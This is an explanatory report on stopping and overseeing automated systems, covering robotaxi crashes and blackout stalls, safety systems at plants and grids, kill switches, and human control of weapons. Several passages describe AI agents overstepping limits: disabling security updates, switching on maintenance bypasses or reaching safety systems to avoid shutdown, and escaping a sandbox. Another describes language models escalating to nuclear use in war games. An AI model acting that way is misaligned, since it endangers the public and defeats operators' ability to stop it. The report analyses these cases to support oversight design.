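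Redirecting an agent requires more cooperation than terminating it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. An operator who pauses an agent to correct it therefore needs to check that it has understood the correction before letting it resume.

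A request to stop is still useful when it is safe to let the agent run for a few more seconds, because a cooperative agent can finish a step that would be dangerous to interrupt and report what it has done. The operator can set a time limit and force the agent to stop if it is still running after that. An agent that is deleting someone's email shouldn't get any extra time. Yue needed a button on her phone that killed the agent's processes on the other computer.

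## Driverless cars: unsafe stops and overloaded human helpers

Stopping a driverless car is harder than killing an email agent's processes, which leaves the rest of the inbox as it was. The car has to slow down among other road users and is still an obstacle once it has stopped. A robotaxi, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, runs much the same loop as other agents. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi badly injured a woman by moving when it should have stayed still. During a power failure there in 2025, robotaxis blocked streets because they failed to move.

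### What counts as a safe stop

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't finish a trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a safe state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, used to define this as a "low-risk operating condition". *Express Terms* (California DMV, 2026), a January draft of revised rules, changed the definition to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The new wording is easier to check, but it doesn't specify how safe the stopping place must be. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a minimal risk condition doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name.

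No way of stopping a driverless car is safe in every situation. Stopping in the lane is usually right if someone may be under the wheels, but on a freeway the next driver may not be able to brake in time, and on tram tracks the car holds up everyone behind it. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep moving to do it, using sensors and software that may be the reason it needs to stop.

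A stop can also get worse with time. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

The right choice depends on the car's surroundings, and a car that has just hit something may have less information about them than usual.

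### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal was blocked by oncoming traffic and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. Koopman reconstructed the collision using a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent, both commissioned by Cruise.

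| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
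| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after about 20 feet |

The pull-over was itself a safety response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, the software pulled the car out of traffic after many collisions and kept it where it was after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over when it should have kept it where it was.

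Exponent found that most of the woman's body was out of view of the lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects (Carrier Management, 2024). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to the decision to move. STPA is meant to find this kind of accident.

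A kill switch couldn't have prevented the dragging, because the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second. But remote staff connected about three seconds after it stopped, so even a short mandatory wait might have let them see the woman and keep the car still. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism.

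Another safeguard limited the harm. The trapped woman's body made a front wheel spin, and the software responded to the loss of grip by slowing the car to a stop, although it still had not recognised that anyone was there. Without this safeguard, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi couldn't have predicted the accident, according to Carrier Management. Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, writes that braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided contact. He also advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The dragging was avoidable either way, since Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still.

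Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a trial of a few million miles would probably have missed it. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, enough for one to ten such collisions if they had had the same fault.

The remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team discovered it only at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. The California DMV, which said Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise had kept its fleet on the road with the same software for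 the three weeks before the suspension.

### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo's cars already waited for help from a person when they were unsure about a traffic light that had gone dark. This practice failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The staff advise the car but don't steer it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

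Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for human help rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or sending them back to depots.

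Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams.

These percentages understate the effects on the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third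 Waymo before other units could get in. Stalled cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The agency warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage in its records. The records are probably also incomplete, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases where first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

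When a car was stuck, the city's fallback was to call Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority. One event overloaded both the remote staff and the hotline, so they weren't independent safeguards.

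There had been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly either. Most reports of incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

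Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this didn't look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". That seems right, since one car waiting for confirmation at a dark light would have caused little trouble. The danger arose because hundreds of cars in the same area followed the same cautious rule.

### Why average demand is the wrong basis for staffing

Suppose 20 staff each handle one request a minute. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If cars send 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute:

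backlog after t minutes = (60 − 20) × t

After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes. If requests then fall to a normal level of 10 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need an hour to clear it, so the 15-minute surge causes delays for 75 minutes in total.

A real backlog can't exceed the number of cars, and new requests become less frequent as more cars get stuck. But stuck cars create traffic jams, which can be hard for other cars to handle and can make each request take longer to resolve.

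If a surge like this happened once a day, demand would average about 10.5 requests a minute over 24 hours. The company would have almost twice the staff needed for that average, and the system would still fail every day.

The average request rate is a reasonable guide to staffing when requests are independent. If cars with unrelated problems send an average of 10 requests a minute, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and staff will soon catch up. But a power failure gives many cars the same problem at once, so their requests arrive together, and idle time earlier in the day doesn't help staff answer them.

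In March 2026 Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day. Whether it is enough in a blackout depends on how many cars could send a request at once and how long each request takes.

Hiring for the peak is expensive, because the company in the example would need 60 people but have work for only 10 on a normal day. Preventing the surge is cheaper. One person could confirm that a whole district has lost power, so that cars don't have to send a separate request at each light. The company could also withdraw some cars when requests start to rise, or have cars wait at the kerb rather than in an intersection. Urgent requests need a separate queue, so that a request from a car that has just hit someone isn't held up behind 600 requests about traffic lights.

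Operators of software agents can expect similar surges in approval requests. If a login service fails, thousands of agents may hit the same error and ask permission for the same workaround within a minute. Even attentive reviewers would answer too late, which is a separate problem from approval fatigue, where reviewers approve too readily. Operators also need to check that the agents' safe default works for the whole fleet, since a pause that is harmless for one agent may stop a business if every agent pauses at once.

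### What changed in 2026

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had added.

Fewer confirmations also mean people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether this is safe depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo didn't give that figure in its account of the outage.

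California adopted new rules on 28 April. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the rules set standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

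The 30-second limit directly addresses the hotline failure, since meeting it in an emergency takes more staff than average demand requires. The two-minute limit may help less, because it applies to the company's instruction, not the car's departure, and a car stuck in gridlock can't obey. The Presidio jam came three days after the emergency provisions took effect, and San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

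The California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August, after asking the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December outage. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, partly because the DMV is responsible for road safety. The approval therefore didn't settle whether Waymo is ready for another blackout.

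In November the DMV responded to a separate danger by barring Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. The cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which the DMV called an "imminent hazard" to public safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that restrictions and fixes imposed after similar incidents in May hadn't stopped the problem. The ban works like a limit on an agent's access. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where its cars had been driving on them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

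## Power grids and industrial plants: safety systems the agent cannot reach

Engineers at refineries, chemical plants and power grids have long assumed that the main controller will sometimes be wrong, so they build a second system that can stop the process independently of it. If AI agents take over more of the control, safety will depend heavily on keeping that second system out of their reach.

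### Advice to operators and direct control

Most of the AI documented in grid control rooms gives advice. California's grid operator, California ISO, has one of the most advanced systems. When a power plant or transmission line needs to go out of service, staff have to check that the rest of the grid can cope. More than 700 new outage requests arrive every day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time.

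California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot that used language models to help manage outage requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the software company OATI built the system after meeting more than 200 of the operator's staff to learn how they worked. OATI executive Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is now in daily use. Every night, AI agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. This account comes from the vendor and omits how often the agents miss a problem.

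Final authority protects the grid only if reviewers also look at requests that the agents didn't flag. A physics-based simulation is a useful extra check. Khuhro describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which agents run a recommended action through conventional grid software to see whether it would overload anything. That software doesn't invent facts as a language model can, although wrong input data could still cause errors in both.

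Other advisory tools are at an earlier stage. In a demonstration by EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, a language model explains data from a single substation. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant that recommends actions to operators who may face 1,000 alarms an hour. At that rate, if its summaries left out one alarm in a thousand, operators would miss about one an hour. The US Energy Department is funding more tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

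Direct control is rarer. The clearest recent case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where agents from the automation company Yokogawa run the unit that removes acid gas from natural gas. They use reinforcement learning rather than a language model. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports early reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% in electricity use. Acid gas usually contains hydrogen sulphide, which can kill, so this counts as a critical deployment.

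There is less public information about water systems. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes on their own but declined to tell reporters which ones. It also plans to use AI for weather forecasts, where mistakes can be expensive even if the AI only gives advice. A one-degree error can put the utility's estimate of power demand off by about 100 megawatts, and buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

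In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list every use of AI in their operations because the extent of that use was unclear, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*.

There is no public record of an AI agent causing a major physical accident at a power grid, water system or industrial plant. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents are known to control such equipment directly, and investigators might not recognise an agent's part in an accident. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

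### How a safety instrumented system works

Suppose a plant heats a liquid in a closed vessel. The main controller adjusts the heat and the flow of liquid to keep the pressure steady. If it makes a mistake, the vessel could burst.

A safety instrumented system guards against this with its own pressure sensors, logic and shut-off valve. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the logic closes the valve, whatever the main controller is doing. Engineers often use a valve that compressed air holds open against a spring. If the air or power fails, the spring closes the valve, so the plant still reaches its safe state. On a power grid, protective relays similarly measure the current and open a circuit breaker when it is too high.

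The safety system's logic is deliberately simple. It isn't designed to save energy or finish a batch, and engineers can test how it responds to each dangerous condition. They can't get the same assurance about an AI agent, because nobody can test every situation it might interpret in a new way.

Engineers rate these systems by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when the plant needs it. The international standard IEC 61508 divides this probability into four safety integrity levels. The figures below apply to systems needed no more than about once a year.

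| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The rating covers the whole chain, because a perfect sensor is useless if the valve sticks. When the parts' failure probabilities are small, engineers can add them. If the sensors fail 0.2% of the time, the logic 0.05% and the valve 0.6%, the total is 0.85%, which is level 2.

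A valve that has stuck open looks normal until someone tries to close it, so the rating also depends on testing:

average probability of failure ≈ yearly failure rate × years between tests ÷ 2

A valve with a 1.2% chance of sticking each year has an average failure probability of 0.6% if the plant tests it annually. If the plant tests it only every three years, that average rises to 1.8%. The total for the chain is then 2.05%, and the system drops to level 1 although its equipment hasn't changed.

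### What happens if the agent can reach the safeguard

Suppose an AI agent controls the vessel and lets the pressure rise dangerously ten times a year. The first safeguard is an operator who responds to an alarm but fails to fix the problem 10% of the time. The second is a safety instrumented system that fails 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both safeguards fail is:

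0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%

With ten dangerous rises a year, the plant can expect one accident a century.

Now suppose the agent can disable the safety system, and does so in 5% of the cases where the operator fails. In the other 95%, the system still has its usual 1% chance of failing:

0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The risk is six times higher, and the plant can expect an accident about every 17 years.

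Removing the agent's access to the safety system would reduce the risk far more than buying a better system. A system that failed only 0.05% of the time would meet level 3, but the combined figure would still be about 0.5%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the agent's access. Without that access, the combined figure would be 0.005%, about a hundred times lower.

An agent can cause an accident without intending to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a computer system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. At a plant, an agent rewarded for production might similarly switch on a bypass meant for maintenance to prevent a safety shutdown.

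Human attackers showed in 2017 that safety systems can be reachable, when they got malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. A key that a person has to turn by hand is also a good safeguard against a software agent, provided that staff return it to the position that blocks changes.

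Shared equipment can make a safety system less independent of the agent, even when the agent has no access to the safety logic. If the agent and the safety system rely on the same pressure sensor and it reads too low, the agent may raise the pressure and the safety system won't respond.

The agent also affects how often the plant needs its safeguards. If it saves energy by running closer to the safety limit and doubles the number of dangerous rises, it doubles the expected number of accidents, even if it can't reach the safety system. Fadhili's reported improvement in process stability suggests that its safeguards are needed less often. But the announcement omits two facts that would be more useful for judging the danger than the steam savings: how often the safety functions had to act, and whether the agents can change those functions' settings.

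### Official guidance since December 2025

The main official guidance for plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance on AI agents mentioned above, which six agencies including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026, is mainly about ordinary computer systems and refers plant operators to the *Principles*.

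| | Plant guidance, December 2025 | Agent guidance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and keep language models out of safety decisions | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, and let people decide in advance which actions need approval |
| Fallback | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Stop and refer uncertain situations to a person |
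| Isolation | Send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the plant's network | Keep high-risk agents in separate areas and prevent agents from changing logs |

The advice on isolation suits tools that only give recommendations. A utility can copy readings to an outside computer through a one-way link, so the AI can analyse them without any route back to the equipment. This removes the kind of route that OpenAI's agents used to escape their sandbox, but a person can still carry out bad advice from the AI.

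An agent that controls a plant must be able to send it commands, so the operator can't isolate the agent completely. The operator has to limit which equipment the agent can adjust and by how much, and keep the safety system separate.

A person can't approve every small valve movement, and the agencies warn that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice. They suggest bringing in a person at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Disagreement between two sensors could be another trigger. This is more realistic than continuous approval, but it works only if the process changes slowly enough for the person to respond.

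The two documents rightly give different advice on fallback, because an office agent that is unsure can usually stop and wait, while a furnace or a power grid still needs a controller. CISA and its partners therefore want operators to set performance and safety limits beyond which conventional automation takes over. They also advise adding AI failures to existing emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. For the fallback to work, the plant has to maintain and test the conventional controller even if it goes unused for years.

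A plant may also acquire AI in equipment it buys for another reason. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA advises buyers to use contracts that require vendors to give details of these features and let buyers turn them off.

Practice can differ greatly from the guidance. At Fadhili, agents control the core process directly, and the announcement lists a large fall in manual intervention as a benefit. The project predates CISA's document, which calls for limiting such control but not banning it. The May restriction to low-risk tasks is stricter, but it mainly concerns agents built on language models.

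None of this guidance is binding. CISA's document explicitly states that it creates no requirements, and that technical standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary computer systems rather than plants. In August, after an incident in which an agent took an unintended action, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The May guidance also recommends STPA, the hazard analysis method used earlier for the hospital agent.

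### What shutdowns and disconnections cost

A safety system can also shut down a plant that is working properly. The plant loses production, and restarting it can be dangerous because temperatures and pressures are changing and staff may be operating equipment by hand. If false shutdowns become common, managers may be tempted to bypass the system.

Engineers can reduce false shutdowns without losing much protection. Suppose a pressure sensor misses a danger 1% of the time and has a 2% chance each year of falsely reporting one. With two independent sensors, either of which can shut down the plant, the chance of missing a danger falls to 0.01%, but the yearly chance of a false shutdown rises to about 4%. Many plants instead use three sensors and shut down when two agree. The chance of missing a danger is then about 0.03%, and a single false reading can't shut down the plant. These figures again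 assume that the sensors fail independently, but three sensors behind the same blocked pipe can all fail together.

CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further mistakes or needless downtime. In their worked example of an AI system that predicts when a generator will fail, they require false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for someone to act on them.

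On a power grid, disconnecting equipment can spread the harm. Suppose three lines share a load of 240 megawatts, so each carries 80, and each can safely carry 110. If someone disconnects one, the other two must carry 120 each. Their relays disconnect them to prevent damage, and the area loses power even though neither line had a fault. A similar process on a much larger scale blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when generators disconnected in quick succession because the voltage was too high. AI played no known part in it.

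An emergency stop for a grid agent should therefore cut off the agent's commands without disconnecting the equipment it controls. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, cite industrial safety systems as a precedent for shutting down AI. They warn that broader shutdowns can cause more disruption, and advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident. For a grid, that could mean revoking the agent's access and handing control to conventional automation. If the agent has already opened the wrong breakers, operators will also have to decide which ones to close and in what order.

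Operators can do this only if they still know how. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need when it fails. Operators at Fadhili now intervene manually less often, which saves work but also gives them less practice. An operator who used to take over twice a week and now does so twice a year may face an emergency after six months without practice.

Training can replace some of that practice. The agencies recommend teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. A plant can also schedule periods of manual control while conditions are calm. These periods reduce the agent's efficiency gains, so managers need to account for them when they calculate its savings.

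## Weapons and nuclear command: decisions reserved for people

Militaries often reserve the decision to attack for a person because, with weapons, automatic action is the danger. In an industrial plant, by contrast, an automatic safety system protects people by acting without waiting for anyone. How much protection comes from reserving the decision for a person depends on what that person can find out in the time available.

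### Approval, veto and full autonomy

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes three degrees of human control. If a person is in the loop, there is an approval gate: the weapon can't attack until someone selects and authorises the target. If a person is on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but someone can stop it. A fully automated weapon acts with no person involved.

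If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, a weapon that needs their approval will not fire, but one that they can only veto will.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that confusing the categories can lead to dangerous oversights when militaries deploy weapons.

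A short decision time can also turn approval into a formality. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to respond when its computer reports an incoming missile. Reading the display takes 10 seconds, and radioing another unit to ask whether the object could be a friendly aircraft takes 40. With one target, the crew can do both. With two, it has 30 seconds for each and must skip the radio calls. With six, it has only enough time to read the display. A person still approves every shot, but only on the basis of what the computer reports. The crew also has a strong reason to approve, because a slow answer could let a real missile through.

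A veto fails even sooner. If the weapon fires five seconds after it displays a target, an operator who needs ten seconds to read the display can't stop the first shot.

It is therefore better to test how often operators refuse to fire when the computer is wrong, under realistic time limits, than to check only that a weapon has a person in the loop.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In 2003, its computers classified targets using rules that engineers had programmed, so it wasn't an AI agent in the modern sense. Crews could let the system fire automatically or control the firing themselves.

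During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot.

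In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could match them. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, but the Tornado's had probably failed. The Patriot unit's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry found that they had followed their rules for self-defence. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

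A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but the decision added little protection because it relied on the same evidence as the computer's classification. The missing radio reply made the computer more likely to report a missile and removed the crew's best reason to doubt that report.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between air defence units. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

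That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the computer misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000. That would produce about four false missile reports alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the reports would be wrong. Operators who had trained mainly for missile attacks would have little reason to expect so many errors.

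The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but this would have helped the Tornado only if the operators had also had another source of information and enough time to use it.

### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models can recommend a response as well as identify a threat, and researchers have used war games to study what the models choose. In the largest recent example, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

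On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The models saw the 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, only as descriptions, without numbers to rank them. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

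The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation, as a share of its games.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made a choice that was already extreme, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

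Reports of the study often give a figure of 95%, but they use it to measure different things. In the paper, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing as well as threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon. Both can be correct, but neither means that each model used nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

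In Payne's war games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less force. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. In one deadline game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look like the most cautious of the three models. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios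 may explain some of the difference.

### How far the games apply to real systems

Payne also summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses.

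Payne's longer games gave models time to build a reputation and exploit it, which most earlier studies didn't allow. But his models played only against each other, so the results can't show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons in the same games. The experts' decisions in the earlier study are some evidence that people would, but that study used older models and only one scenario.

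The games do show that developers can't assume a language model will treat nuclear weapons as off limits. They also give testers a reason to check how a model behaves as a deadline approaches, since one that is restrained at first may then act very differently.

These results are a poor guide to how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike. Each model was playing a national leader in a contest it could win, and nobody would die if it chose badly. A military is more likely to use a model to summarise reports or compare options for officers, who can reject what it produces. Each model's percentages also come from only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Claude Sonnet 4's record of no all-out wars is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, even if the appearances are treated as independent. All three models are also weaker than the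 best ones available in late 2026.

A more informative test would give officers a model's advice during a simulated crisis, with the time limits and data they would have in a real one. Researchers could then measure how often bad advice changed the officers' decisions.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

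Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

Some supervised weapons don't need the senior reviews, including systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people. Such attacks leave little time for approval, which is a good reason to allow automatic fire. But Patriot was doing this kind of job in 2003, so the exemption makes the testing that the directive still requires more important.

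NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" means that the operator approves each target, the statement goes further than the directive's text.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from switching off a system that soldiers depend on, but the military also can't count on the supplier to stop an agent that misbehaves.

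A Senate committee wanted to put more detail into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would require a way to interrupt or end a weapon's operation, a fallback to manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. Much of the draft follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any autonomous weapon that uses AI (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

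### US rules and international statements on nuclear launch

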